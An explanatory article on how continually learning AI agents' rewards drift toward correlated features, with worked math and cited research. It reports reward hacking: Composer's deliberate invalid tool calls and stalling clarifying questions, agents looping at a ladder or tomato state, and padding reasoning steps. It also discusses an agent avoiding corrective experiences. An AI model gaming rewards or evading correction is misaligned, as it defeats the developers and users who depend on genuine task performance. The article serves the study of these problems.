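# Reward drift toward unintended stimuli in long-running AI agents

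## What it means for an agent's reward to drift

Reward drift is a change in what an AI agent pursues while it is in use. An agent that keeps learning after its release may gradually come to pursue something that merely used to accompany its reward, and neglect what its designers meant the reward to measure. An agent is a program that takes actions, such as answering a customer or editing a file. Many agents get part of their behavior from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a score for them, and shifts toward the actions that scored well. The score only approximates what the designers want. For example, a company can't measure good service directly, so it measures something that usually accompanies good service but also accompanies many other things.

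For most of the time that companies have sold language models, developers trained a model, tested it, and left its weights (the numbers inside the network that determine its behavior) unchanged until the next version, so the question of what reward drift means rarely came up. Some products now keep learning between versions, and people use "drift" loosely for several different events.

### A support agent and its score

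Suppose a shop runs a support agent that answers customers by chat. Customers can rate each conversation from one to five when it ends, and the shop takes a high rating as a sign that the agent solved the problem. Highly rated conversations often contain an apology, because the agent apologizes when a parcel has gone missing and then sends another, and customers are grateful for the second parcel. The apology is a correlated feature, meaning that it is usually present when the agent is rewarded, but the shop never set out to measure it.

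*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard vocabulary. At each step the agent observes a state, selects an action and receives a reward, which is a single number. For the shop, the state is the conversation so far, the action is the next reply, and the reward is zero until the rating comes in. The agent's policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible action, given what has happened so far. The reward signal is the number and the whole process that produces it. Here that process consists of the rating form, the customers who choose to fill it in, and the code that converts their star ratings into scores.

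Most customers will close the window without rating the conversation. So the shop trains a second network, called a reward model, on the rated conversations and uses it to predict the missing scores. The model can only reproduce patterns in the rated conversations, and apologies are one of those patterns.

Learned value is easy to confuse with reward. It is the agent's own estimate of the future reward that a situation or action leads to. In the usual notation, the quantity that the agent estimates is

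Q(s, a) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …],

the expected sum of rewards after taking action a in state s, where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. An apology in the first line of a chat earns nothing at that moment. If chats that began with one have tended to end in fives, its learned value can still be high, because learning passes value back from a reward to whatever came before it. (Some training methods keep no separate estimate and adjust the policy directly. In those, learned value shows only in which actions the policy favors.)

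Commercial scoring has the same gaps as the shop's. Intercom's *Was that helpful?* (2025) describes how the company's support agent, Fin, asks customers whether an answer helped. A small trained classifier then sorts the replies into positive, negative or no feedback. A positive reply makes the case a "confirmed resolution." If the customer doesn't reply and no human had to step in, the case is an "assumed resolution," so a customer who gives up and leaves counts as a success. The company prices each resolution at $0.99. In testing, the classifier missed about 9% of the replies that a larger language model had marked negative, and the larger model also makes mistakes. Intercom presents the classifier as a way of counting resolutions, not as a training reward. But VentureBeat reports that the company trained its answering model with reinforcement learning "grounded in real resolution outcomes,"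 and those outcomes have to come from some process like this one.

### Two ways to keep learning after release

An agent can keep learning through online updates, which change its weights using data gathered while it is in use. Cursor, which makes a code editor, did this with its coding model, Composer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Software in the editor turns users' responses into reward signals, and the engineers collect billions of tokens of interaction with the current version. A training step then adjusts all the weights, a set of tests checks for regressions, and the new version goes out to users. Each cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison on live users, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Cursor had earlier trained its autocomplete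 model, Tab, on whether users accepted or rejected each suggestion, according to RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025). It is unclear whether the Composer loop still runs in December 2026.

Other companies close the same loop more slowly. Fin, as Intercom now calls itself, trains its models on past customer conversations, and its Apex 2.0 model combines a stronger base model with new training data and what the company learned from running Apex 1.0. That is periodic retraining, with people looking at the results in between. (Support agents of this kind are now big business: Salesforce (2026) agreed in June to buy Fin for about $3.6 billion.)

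The second route is through notes that the agent writes about past tasks, which the software gives back to it on later ones without changing its weights. Vendors now offer this as a general feature. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), a post from May, lists memory as in public beta and announces a research preview of "dreaming," a scheduled process that searches past sessions for patterns and rewrites the stored notes. Salesforce announced Agent Memory on December 3, 2026. A note can also change the behavior of an agent that didn't write it. *Salesforce gives AI agents identities of their own and a collective memory* (Dotson, 2026) offers the example of a customer who tells a sales agent that the company plans to expand into Europe, which a marketing agent could later use.

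Reward can also get into text memory, though less directly. Anthropic's product lets a developer write a rubric. A separate grader checks the agent's work against it and sends the work back for another try. If the agent then stores a note on what passed the grader's check, the note will preserve the grader's quirks after the task ends.

How far an agent can drift depends on how it learns. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* treats work after release as further training, with the new objective of doing well at the agent's job, and expects the agent to become more like one that scores well on that job. As a human parallel, it suggests that rewarding employees for the hours they bill can make them report those hours less honestly. The essay's main concern is change that is both illegible and unbounded, meaning that the agent can end up arbitrarily far from the version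 its developers tested. Weight updates are more likely to be both than notes in plain language, which people can at least read and delete.

### Five things that "drift" can name

In most of machine learning, drift means a change in the world. In *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning*, Cossu, Giannini and colleagues (2026) call it "real" drift when the right answer to the same input changes, and "virtual" drift when new kinds of input appear but the old answers stay right. The learner should adapt in both cases. If the shop's customers really came to care more about courtesy than about their parcels, the agent would be right to apologize more.

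Suppose instead that what customers want hasn't changed, but six months after release the agent apologizes in twice as many conversations as in its first week. At least five things could explain the increase.

The scoring may have changed. For example, the shop might have retrained its reward model on recent conversations, and the new model might score a reply with an apology higher than the same reply without one. This is signal change, and the shop can detect it without examining the agent by rescoring a file of old replies. If the same text gets a different score, the signal has changed.

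If the old replies score exactly as before, the change may be in the agent's own estimates. In value transfer, the agent comes to value the apology itself, while the reward signal doesn't change. For example, given a choice between a curt reply that fixes the problem and a gracious apology that doesn't, an agent that chose the curt reply at release would now choose the apology, even though the signal still scores the curt reply higher.

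A habit can produce the same choice. In that case, the words "my parcel is late" trigger an apology whether or not anything good still comes of it, and no preference is involved. One classic test, outcome devaluation, makes the outcome worthless and checks whether the behavior stops. For example, the shop might tell the agent that ratings no longer count. An agent that apologized only to get ratings, and that can act on the news, should stop. But the apologies would continue if they came from habit or if value had transferred to the apology itself, so this test can't distinguish the two. A further test is whether the agent finds new ways to apologize when the usual trigger is missing. An agent that values apologies should do this, for instance by bringing up last month's delay in a chat where nothing has gone wrong, whereas an agent acting from habit would not.

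In a memory-driven shift, the agent's behavior changes because of its stored notes, not its weights. For example, it may read a line such as "customers respond well when we apologize first" before every chat. This is the easiest of the five shifts to check, because the old behavior returns when the same weights run with an empty memory. Some products make the check simple. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes an audit log that traces each memory to the agent and session it came from, and a way to return to an earlier version. The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn* notes that Dreaming leaves the original memory intact when it builds a new one, so a before-and-after comparison should be possible there too. *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem* (Bronsdon, 2026) reports, at second hand, an experiment showing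 that stored text can do real harm. Once the facts had changed, an agent that only ever added to its memory scored 0.21, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31.

The last possibility is that the agent has not changed. It favored apologies from the day of its release, but the fault didn't show in the first months because nearly every customer had a complaint. Then the shop began selling gift cards, and people started to write in with simple questions. This is a late-revealed error. Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when an agent competently pursues the wrong goal because that goal matched the right one throughout training. Developers can test for a late-revealed error by giving today's conversations to a copy of the agent saved in release week. If the old copy apologizes just as much, only the customers' questions have changed. Cossu and colleagues describe a similar problem in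 ordinary classifiers, which they call "zoom-in" drift, where inputs become concentrated in a region that was rare in training and that the model had learned only roughly.

An agent can also go wrong by failing to change. In *Space-Sampled Value Decay*, Störck, Hartmann and colleagues (2026) study learning agents in changing environments, such as a simulated car whose engine slowly loses power. An agent's value estimates for situations it no longer visits can stay at their old, often too high, levels because no new experience corrects them. To an observer, an agent acting on a stale estimate might seem to have acquired an odd new preference.

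The five can reinforce one another. For example, if an agent apologizes more, for whatever reason, the records will contain more apologies, and the shop may train its next reward model on those records.

### Exploiting the reward and preferring the feature

Reward hacking means getting a high reward by a route the designers did not intend. It requires only a flawed reward signal, and Jackson and colleagues report two cases from Composer. The engineers had been discarding any training example in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the negative score. The engineers responded by counting these calls as failures. Later, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it had not written. The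 share of responses with edits started to fall, and the engineers changed the reward function.

Training can produce the first trick without any insight from Composer, although they write that Composer "figured out" the trick. If honest attempts at hard tasks keep losing points and broken calls never do, training makes broken calls more common by default.

It is unclear whether Composer came to prefer asking questions or was only exploiting the reward signal. Here, an agent prefers a feature if it will give up reward to get it, which implies nothing about feelings. A pure exploit should fade once the signal stops rewarding it, whereas a lasting preference should persist for a while even when it reduces the agent's reward. The editing rate stabilized after the engineers changed the reward, which fits an exploit. But this is weak evidence, because they kept training the model, and enough training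 against a real preference would weaken that too. Measuring how much reward the model gave up along the way, and for how long, would better distinguish the two.

The shop cannot show that its agent values apologies in themselves by stopping training, switching off the ratings and watching it continue to apologize. A network with fixed weights keeps behaving the same way whatever happens to the score, because nothing feeds the new score back to it. The shop has to either let the agent learn under the new signal and measure how long its behavior takes to change, or tell the agent what has changed and see whether it acts on that information.

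### What the evidence has to show

In the shop's ordinary conversations, apologies and high ratings occur together, so an agent that pursues apologies looks just like one that pursues high ratings, however many of these conversations are examined. Any test for drift must therefore first separate the feature from the reward. For the shop, this means writing test conversations that offer either an apology or a solution, but not both, and seeing which the agent favors.

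The second requirement is to repeat the measurement over time, because a single measurement cannot show drift. Suppose the separated test shows, six months in, that the agent takes the apology. That result is true of the agent at that time, but it fits a late-revealed error as well as it fits value transfer. The shop needs to run the same test conversations at release and at intervals afterward, with learning switched off so that the test does not train the agent. It also needs to rescore its file of old replies each time and run the later versions both with and without their memory.

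Routine monitoring tends to measure an agent repeatedly without separating the feature from the reward. Engineers who work with data streams commonly use what Cossu and colleagues call test-then-train evaluation, in which the model predicts each new item, receives the right answer, and then learns from it. This produces a continuous record of errors, and automatic detectors can flag a jump. But the items come from live traffic, where the feature and the reward still occur together, so an agent whose reward has drifted may keep a steady or even rising score. Cursor's loop tested every new version before release, a degree of repetition few laboratories could match, but the tests, as Jackson and colleagues describe them, checked for regressions in coding. Cursor caught the clarifying questions by monitoring the model's behavior in use, which can only track features that someone has already thought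 of.

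## How learning spreads value from a reward to the features that accompany it

An agent that valued only rewards would have no reason to take the steps that lead to them. Most reinforcement learning methods therefore spread value from the reward back to earlier steps, so a support agent can come to value an apology even when its learning rule works as intended. Value also divides among features that are present together. Both processes change the agent's own estimates, so both are forms of value transfer. The same confusion can enter the reward signal through a different process, which starts with the people whose choices train a reward model. They often favor a step because of what they expect it to lead to.

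### A cue that comes before the reward

Temporal-difference learning corrects an estimate by comparing it with a slightly later one. The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* explains the idea with a drive home from work. A driver leaves the office expecting a 30-minute trip. Five minutes later, the driver reaches the car, sees that it is raining, and expects another 35 minutes, or 40 in total. The driver can move the estimate for "leaving the office" toward 40 right away, before getting home, because the estimate made at the car uses more information.

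In the simplest version of the method, V(s) is the agent's current estimate of the future reward from state s. The agent moves from s to the next state s′, receives a reward R, and makes the change

V(s) ← V(s) + α[R + γV(s′) − V(s)].

The quantity in brackets is the temporal-difference error, the gap between what the agent expected in s and what it expects one step later, counting the reward it has just received. Neuroscientists have compared this error with the firing of dopamine neurons, which a later section covers. The learning rate α sets the fraction of the gap that each update closes, and γ discounts later rewards as before.

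Suppose a reward of 1 always follows a certain cue, after which the episode ends. The learning rate is 0.2 and the cue's value starts at zero. Nothing comes after the reward, so the error is simply 1 − V. The first trial raises the cue's value from 0 to 0.2. The second closes a fifth of the remaining gap of 0.8, which brings the value to 0.36. Every trial leaves 80% of the gap, so after n trials

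V(cue) = 1 − 0.8ⁿ,

which is 0.67 after 5 trials and 0.89 after 10. The cue itself has paid nothing at any point.

If another cue comes before this one, no reward directly follows it, so the agent adjusts the earlier cue's value toward the later cue's value. With γ set to 1 for simplicity, the earlier cue's value lags behind, at 0.26 after 5 trials and 0.62 after 10, but approaches the same final value of 1. In a longer chain, value moves back one cue per trial, so a cue ten steps before the reward first gains value on the tenth trial.

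The same rule lowers a cue's value when the reward stops. Each time the agent meets the cue without the reward, the error is −V and the cue loses a fifth of its value, so a value of 0.89 falls to 0.29 after 5 trials and 0.10 after 10. If the agent avoids the cue, the old estimate doesn't change, which is the stale-value problem that Störck and colleagues studied. The next section covers whether deployed agents get enough corrective experience.

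The cue's value of 0.89 is a nearly correct forecast, since a reward of 1 follows the cue. It doesn't mean that the agent prefers the cue to the reward. Once training has finished, V(cue) is 1. If the agent can then either collect the reward or stay at the cue for another step, and γ is 0.9, collecting the reward is worth 1. Staying gives no immediate reward and leaves the agent at the cue, so it is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the agent collects the reward. Visiting the cue twice brings the agent nothing extra, because the cue's value is a forecast of a single reward.

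A high learned value for apologies would therefore be weak evidence of a problem in the shop's agent. An agent that had learned its job perfectly would also value an opening apology if good outcomes usually followed one. The agent prefers the apology, meaning it gives up reward to get it, only if it overestimates what an apology leads to when the solution is missing. A table with one entry per state doesn't produce that error by itself if "apology with solution" and "apology without solution" have separate entries, but real agents don't have such tables.

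### Features that share the credit

No agent could store a separate value for every conversation that a customer might have. It describes each conversation by its features and computes a value from those. In a linear model, the simplest kind, the agent multiplies the strength of each feature by a learned weight and adds up the results:

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂.

Let x₁ be the intended feature, a solved problem, with strength 1, and let x₂ be the apology, with strength 2. Every chat contains both and gets a reward of 1. Any weights w₁ and w₂ that satisfy w₁ + 2w₂ = 1 predict this reward perfectly. All of the predicted reward comes from the solution if the weights are 1 and 0, and from the apology if they are 0 and 0.5. There are infinitely many pairs in between, and the rewards provide no basis for choosing among them.

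The training method chooses. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the prediction error multiplied by the strength of that weight's feature, so the weight on the apology always moves twice as far as the weight on the solution. With both weights starting at zero and a learning rate of 0.1, training goes like this:

| Updates | Weight on the solution | Weight on the apology | Predicted reward |
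|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.175 | 0.35 | 0.875 |
| Limit | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |

At the end, the solution contributes 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 to the prediction, and the apology, the correlated feature, contributes 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, or 80% of the predicted value. A stronger feature's weight grows faster, and the model then multiplies that weight by the feature's strength, so the apology's share is x₂²/(x₁² + x₂²). That share would be 50% if the two features were equally strong and 90% if the apology were three times as strong as the solution.

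This happens because gradient descent on a linear problem with squared error converges to the solution whose weights have the smallest sum of squares, as *Deep learning* (2021), a survey of the statistical theory, describes. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) states this as a theorem for problems with more weights than data points, a small enough learning rate and a suitable starting point, such as zero. In the shop's case, the sum of squares is 1 for the intended weights, 0.25 for the apology alone and 0.2 for the weights that training finds.

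The update contains the error and the strength of each feature, but no term for which feature caused the reward. If customers really did give their ratings for the apology, the training data would be the same, and so would the weights. The split depends on salience, meaning how strongly a feature shows up in the agent's input. Repeating a feature has the same effect as strengthening it. Suppose the solution appears as a single tracking number, as it may, while the apology appears as four separate inputs of strength 1 (a "sorry," a softened tone, the customer's name and a closing thanks). Each of the four would get a weight of 0.2, and together they would again carry 80% of the value.

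While the features stay together, the error is invisible, since the model predicts every reward correctly. It shows when they come apart. The model values an apology without a solution at 0.8 and a solution without an apology at 0.2, although the reward signal would give them 0 and 1. An agent that acts on these estimates chooses the apology and gives up the reward. This is value transfer, and by the test of giving up reward it is also a preference, though one that rests on a wrong forecast. (An apology twice as strong as any in training would bring the predicted value of a solved chat to 1.8, more than any chat has ever earned, which is one reason to expect exaggerated features to be attractive.)

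The 80% figure assumes that the agent starts with both weights at zero, which a deployed agent doesn't. *Deep learning* adds that gradient descent from any other starting point converges to the solution closest to that point. If the shop's agent has the intended weights, 1 and 0, at release, its prediction error is zero and the apology gains no weight however many chats follow. If it starts with 0.5 and 0, the missing half of the reward is split one to four between the intended feature and the apology, so the apology ends up carrying 40% of the value. Even with perfect weights at release, if customers become more generous and the usual reward rises from 1 to 1.5, the apology gets 0.4 of the 0.5 increase. On this account, value transfers during deployment only if some lasting change makes the agent's predictions wrong while the two features still occur together.

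The calculation also assumes that the two features always occur together. If some chats separate them, one pair of weights fits the data best, and a linear model will find it. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, trained classifiers on artificial data with two features that varied partly independently, and found that linear models were relatively unbiased toward the stronger one. But finding the best weights can take a long time. Suppose 5% of the shop's chats contain a solution and no apology, and still get a reward of 1. Then the only weights that fit every chat are 1 for the solution and 0 for the apology. Gradient descent first brings the weights close to 0.2 and 0.4, and then moves toward 1 and 0 about 120 times more slowly.

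The slow phase occurs because a model learns quickly along directions in which the data vary a lot and slowly along the others. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) analyzes this for linear networks trained on clustered data. The error along each direction shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate, t is training time and λ, the direction's eigenvalue, measures how prominent the direction is in the data. When most examples share a shortcut, such as a water background in 95% of a dataset's waterbird photographs, the shortcut has a large eigenvalue and the network learns it first.

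Lim and colleagues showed that the shortcut keeps a larger influence even after training has converged, if the examples within each group differ enough from one another. Suppose each of two labels has a large group of typical examples (45% of the data) and a small group of exceptions (5%). The centers of the groups are at distance 1 from the origin and at right angles to one another, and the variance within each group is 0.5. Their formula then gives weights of 0.47 to the directions of the typical groups and 0.09 to those of the exceptions. With almost no variance, all four weights would be close to 1. This result is compatible with the finding of little bias in linear models, because Hermann and colleagues changed how strong a feature was, while Lim and colleagues changed how many examples supported it.

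Modern agents use deep nonlinear networks, in which a feature's strength affects how much the network relies on it, even when the features don't always occur together. Hermann and colleagues trained deep networks on two features that each matched the label 90% of the time, and the networks relied more on the stronger one. When one feature was amplified 64-fold and its reliability lowered to 85%, the networks still relied on it more than an optimal classifier would, and adding layers increased this bias. The researchers repeated the test with pictures of a circle and a square, where the color of each shape indicated the label. A standard image network relied on the larger shape's color even when that color was less reliable.

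All of these experiments used classifiers with fixed labels. An agent's value network is trained with the same kind of gradient step, but its targets shift as its own estimates change, so there is no good reason to expect the same percentages. The direction of the effect is probably the same. The effect should also occur in reward models, since they are networks too. If the shop's reward model divides credit in the same way, the apology gets a large share of the predicted rating, and the reward signal itself is then at fault.

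### Reward models that score the means

Another weakness of reward models has more to do with the people who supply the data. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) introduces it with the example of Alice, who has an AI assistant and chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the first case the assistant should cook more vegetables, and in the second it should look for a healthier ice cream, but Alice's choice looks the same in both. If the assistant concludes in the second case that she wants vegetables for their own sake, it has mistaken a means for an end.

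Their name for the mistake is conflation of reward and value. Let r be the true reward, and let V* be the value of each state under the best policy, which here means how much more than the average the agent will collect from that state onward. Let r̂ be the proxy, the reward that the agent actually receives. The proxy conflates the two if

cr̂ + k = (1 − β)r + βV*,

for some positive c, some constant k and some β above 0 and up to 1. The constants c and k only change the scale, which makes no difference to which policy is best. The degree of conflation is β. At 0.1, the proxy is nine parts reward and one part value. At 1, value has replaced reward completely.

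Marklund and colleagues use an environment with three states to show that a proxy that rewards promising states can do harm, rather than simply leading the agent to do the task as a person would. In the common state, the reward is 0. In the second state, the means, it is −1, because getting to the goal carries a penalty. In the third, the goal, it is a large number M. If the agent tries to leave the common state, it reaches the means with a small probability ε and otherwise stays where it is. From the means, it can move to the goal with certainty. From the goal, it always returns to the common state. The agent can stay in the common state or at the means indefinitely.

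Let M be 20 and ε be 0.01, and suppose the proxy is correct everywhere except at the means, where it gives a reward of M/20 = 1 instead of −1. An agent that cycles through to the goal spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one at the means and one at the goal, so a cycle averages 102 steps. Its true reward is −1 + 20 = 19 per cycle, or about 0.19 per step, and its proxy reward is 1 + 20 = 21 per cycle, or about 0.21 per step. An agent that stays at the means gets a proxy reward of 1 on every step.

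| Policy | Proxy reward per step | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at the means | 1 | −1 |
| Cycle through to the goal | 0.21 | 0.19 |

The best policy under the proxy therefore averages −1, the lowest average any policy can reach in this environment. Marklund and colleagues call this result severe misalignment.

With these numbers, the value of the means is 18.6 higher than that of the common state, so even slight conflation (a small β) raises the proxy at the means a good deal. A β of about 0.10 reproduces the proxy above almost exactly, but the best policy switches earlier, at about 0.06. The agent behaves perfectly below that point, and just above it the true reward drops from 0.19 to −1. For large M and small ε, the switch comes at roughly 1/M + ε, so it takes less conflation when the goal is more valuable and harder to reach. Performance doesn't decline gradually, which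 makes the problem harder to notice early.

Marklund and colleagues prove three theorems. The first is that for any fixed degree of conflation in this environment, however small, every policy that is best under the proxy earns a true average of −1 if M is large enough and ε is small enough. The bounds in the proof, given in an appendix to the extended version, are conservative. For β = 0.1, they require M to exceed 900, while M = 20 was enough in the worked case.

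The second theorem shows how conflation can arise. Developers often train a reward model by showing people two short clips of behavior and asking which is better. People judge a clip partly by where it ends, but the usual method assumes that they compare only the rewards earned within the clips. The lecture notes *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) give the example of a robot on a grid with treasure in one corner. If the robot doesn't reach the treasure in either clip, the usual assumption implies that a person should be indifferent between them, yet most people would choose the one in which the robot moves toward the treasure.

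Suppose that people judge a clip by its rewards plus the value of its last state. Suppose also that each comparison shows two single steps from the same starting state, that the comparisons link all the states together, and that data are unlimited. Then, by the theorem, the learned reward for each state equals the value people assign to it, plus a constant. Value is completely conflated with reward, and β equals 1 when people's values match V*. This happens because both clips start in the same state, so the reward for that state cancels out and the choice depends only on the values of the two end states. The method has no separate term for value, so it can fit the choices only by counting value as reward.

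The third theorem combines the other two. In the three-state environment, a reward learned in this way always leads to a true average of −1 if M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²). For ε = 0.01, M need only exceed 1.01. With M = 20, staying at the means earns 18.6 per step under the learned reward (counting the common state as 0), while cycling earns 0.38. When the clips are longer than one step, the method recovers a mixture of reward and value.

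The second and third theorems depend on the assumed model of human choice. The model is plausible, but real raters surely fall somewhere between counting only what they see and counting everything they foresee.

### Where conflation does the most damage

Marklund and colleagues expect severe failure in environments where the agent can't often visit some high-reward states but can often visit other states that have high value and an actual reward well below average. Their theorem on slight conflation covers only the three-state example, and they leave a general version to future work. They also consider their definition of conflation too strict for real settings, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact blend of r and V*.

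The shop's chats seem to have both properties. A solved problem ends the conversation, so the agent can't collect that reward again from the same customer. But it can apologize or promise to look into the matter as often as the customer tolerates, and each unfulfilled promise makes the service worse. Marklund and colleagues describe a similar hypothetical case, an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment often begins by asking patients to resist a compulsion for perhaps a minute, then for longer and longer. Cured patients leave, so if the reward model scores each brief success, the policy that earns the most reward may be to repeat the one-minute exercise forever.

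The clearest observed case comes from the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player must use a ladder on the way to a key, and finishing the level ends the game. Marklund and colleagues describe agents that Ibarz and colleagues trained in 2018 with a reward model that scored the top of the ladder highly. The agents climbed to the top rung and stayed there. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports a similar error in a small grid world where the task is to water tomatoes. The true reward function rewarded only the first visit to each tomato, but the one learned from preferences rewarded every visit, and the agent looped in a single tomato state. The error persisted after training on a large set of preferences. The researchers cite Marklund and colleagues for the diagnosis.

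Language models show a related failure when developers deliberately reward intermediate steps. In *Stop Summation* (2025), the score for an answer during training was the sum of the scores for its steps. Steps that looked like thinking scored well, so the model produced more of them and made fewer attempts at a solution. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a video-editing agent received one reward for good working practices and another for the final result. After the 30th update, the practices reward kept rising while the results reward fell. The agent kept gathering evidence and often stopped before committing to an answer. Reducing the weight on the practices reward to zero between updates 20 and 30 prevented this, and the agent then averaged 0.568 across three types of task, compared with 0.559 for an agent trained on results alone.

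These cases support the mechanism, but none of them is itself reward drift. Each reward function was flawed from the start, and the agent took time to exploit the flaw. The theorems also treat the proxy as fixed. Conflation produces signal change only if it increases while the agent is in use, which could easily happen when a company retrains its reward model. Suppose the shop first trained its reward model on whether parcels arrived, and later retrained it on customers' choices between pairs of half-finished chats. Customers would choose the chat that seemed to be going well, and the new model would begin to reward chats for seeming to go well.

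From then on the agent collects that reward at every visit, which distinguishes conflation from the first example, where the agent valued the cue at 0.89 but gained nothing by returning to it. If the reward model also gives a reward of 0.89 for the cue, each return earns that amount again, and staying can be worth more than going on. One remedy is essentially to take back the reward for reaching a promising state when the agent leaves it, so that going around in circles earns nothing. Marklund and colleagues cite a 1999 result by Ng, Harada and Russell, who showed how to reward progress this way without changing which policies are best.

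Another option is to score each action by its advantage, which is its value minus the value of the best action in the same state. The best action scores zero and every worse one scores below zero. In theory, replacing the reward entirely with the advantage leaves the best policy unchanged. But in the experiments of Knox and colleagues (2024), which Marklund and colleagues also discuss, agents did poorly when the learned reward only approximated the advantage. Van Roy's notes describe a more direct fix, changing the model of human choice so that it learns reward and value as two separate functions. The separation would have to be very good, though. With a goal worth 20 and a 1% chance of progress at each step, β would have to stay below about 0.06.

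## Does continued learning correct the error or compound it?

Learning from reward is meant to correct an agent that overvalues a correlated feature, because the agent loses reward when it acts on the mistake. Whether continued learning after release returns the agent to what its designers wanted depends on which experiences it gets, what scores them, and whether its own behavior ends up in its training data.

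### The case for correction

After training on chats where apologies and solutions always appeared together, the shop's agent valued an apology without a solution at 0.8 and a solution without an apology at 0.2. More experience will fix this if the agent encounters chats that contain one without the other, the reward signal scores them correctly, and each resulting update is large enough to outweigh what the agent learns between those chats.

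Suppose that one chat in 1,000 contains an apology but no solution, and gets a reward of 0. In 10,000 chats, the agent has about 10 of these corrective chats. With the learning rate of 0.1 used before, the first one lowers the weight on the apology from 0.4 to 0.24. If no other chats changed the weight in between, ten of them would lower the predicted value of a bare apology from 0.8 to below 0.01.

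But 999 ordinary chats follow each correction. The model now predicts only 0.68 for a chat with both features, which still earns 1, so the next few ordinary chats raise both weights again. The apology's weight rises more, back to 0.368, because updates are larger for the stronger feature. The ordinary chats undo 80% of the correction, so each cycle of 1,000 chats lowers the apology's value by 8%, or by 0.8% if the learning rate is ten times smaller.

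| Learning rate | Value of a bare apology after 10,000 chats | Chats until the agent favors the solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.35 | about 6,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.74 | about 59,000 |

Continued learning corrects the error here, but it can be slow. The second row is probably the better guide to large models, since developers tend to update them in small steps. However, a linear model's learning rate doesn't translate directly to a deep network.

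The agent's error speeds up its own correction. An agent that overvalues apologies will offer them in place of solutions more often, and each time it does, it gets another corrective experience. If this happens in one chat in 50 instead of one in 1,000, the agent gets 200 corrective experiences over 10,000 chats instead of 10.

People can also correct an agent deliberately. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* counts this among the benefits of continual learning, because developers who see an agent misbehave in a new situation can quickly retrain it on that situation. This may work better than the usual fix of rewriting the agent's instructions. The essay adds that a method that teaches an agent its job well may not teach it good values equally well.

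### How correction fails

Continued learning tends to correct an agent's overvaluing of a feature, but not its undervaluing. An agent that values a solution without an apology at 0.2 has little reason to send one, and if it never does, it never learns that the solution would have earned 1. Agents usually try fewer random actions as they learn, so they also become less likely to find this out by accident.

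A more capable agent might avoid correction deliberately. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes compares this to his own refusal to try cigarettes because he doesn't want to start wanting them. Such avoidance protects the agent's existing desires, good or bad. But the shop's agent wouldn't need this foresight, since preferring other actions would be enough to keep it away from the corrective chats.

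Byrnes also draws on the writer Scott Alexander's idea of a "trapped prior," an expectation that generates its own evidence. If the thought of a spider makes someone's heart race, meeting a harmless garden spider feels alarming, and the alarm seems to confirm that spiders are dangerous, so even thousands of encounters may not weaken the fear. An agent that graded its own work could get stuck similarly, because its belief that apologies are good would raise the grade of every reply that contained one.

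More experience also can't correct an error that is also in the reward signal. If the shop's reward model gives 0.8 for a bare apology, an agent that expects 0.8 learns nothing from the chat. If the agent had correct values at release, continued learning would replace them with the reward model's incorrect ones. Continued learning therefore removes value transfer only when the reward signal is right.

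The agent may even change the people who provide the signal. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) models a loop in which a system's outputs shape users' preferences, and those preferences then determine which data it trains on next. The shop's customers might get used to apologies and start marking down replies without one. This change is hard to classify because the customers' new preference is real, but the agent caused it.

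### When an agent's outputs become its training data

Suppose that 1% of an agent's replies show some trait, such as a verbal tic, and that each round of retraining raises the odds of the trait by 10%. The odds are the share of replies with the trait divided by the share without it, so they start at 1/99. After n rounds the share of replies with the trait is

p = 1.1ⁿ / (99 + 1.1ⁿ).

| Rounds | Share of replies with the trait |
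|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 10 | 2.6% |
| 25 | 9.9% |
| 50 | 54% |
| 75 | 93% |
| 100 | 99% |

A team that read a few hundred replies after the tenth round could easily attribute the increase to chance. Cursor's loop runs one round every five hours, and at that pace 50 rounds take a little over ten days.

A constant factor of this kind follows from a fairly simple model of how people choose. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, consider image generators that offer several pictures for each request. The user keeps one, and the developers train the next version on the pictures that users kept. A user picks picture x with probability proportional to e^r(x), where r(x) measures how much users like it. If each user chooses from a very large number of pictures, and the new version reproduces the choices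 perfectly, then one round of retraining gives

new p(x) = p(x) · e^r(x) / E[e^r],

where E[e^r] is an average over the old version's pictures. That average is the same for every picture, so in each round the odds between two pictures change by a factor of e raised to the difference in their r.

A very weak preference can produce a 10% rise. It takes a difference in r of only 0.095, which means that a user offered one picture of each kind would pick the favored kind 52% of the time. The rise also depends on how many pictures users choose from. If they always choose between two, the same preference raises the odds by a little under 5% per round, and the trait reaches about 9% after 50 rounds.

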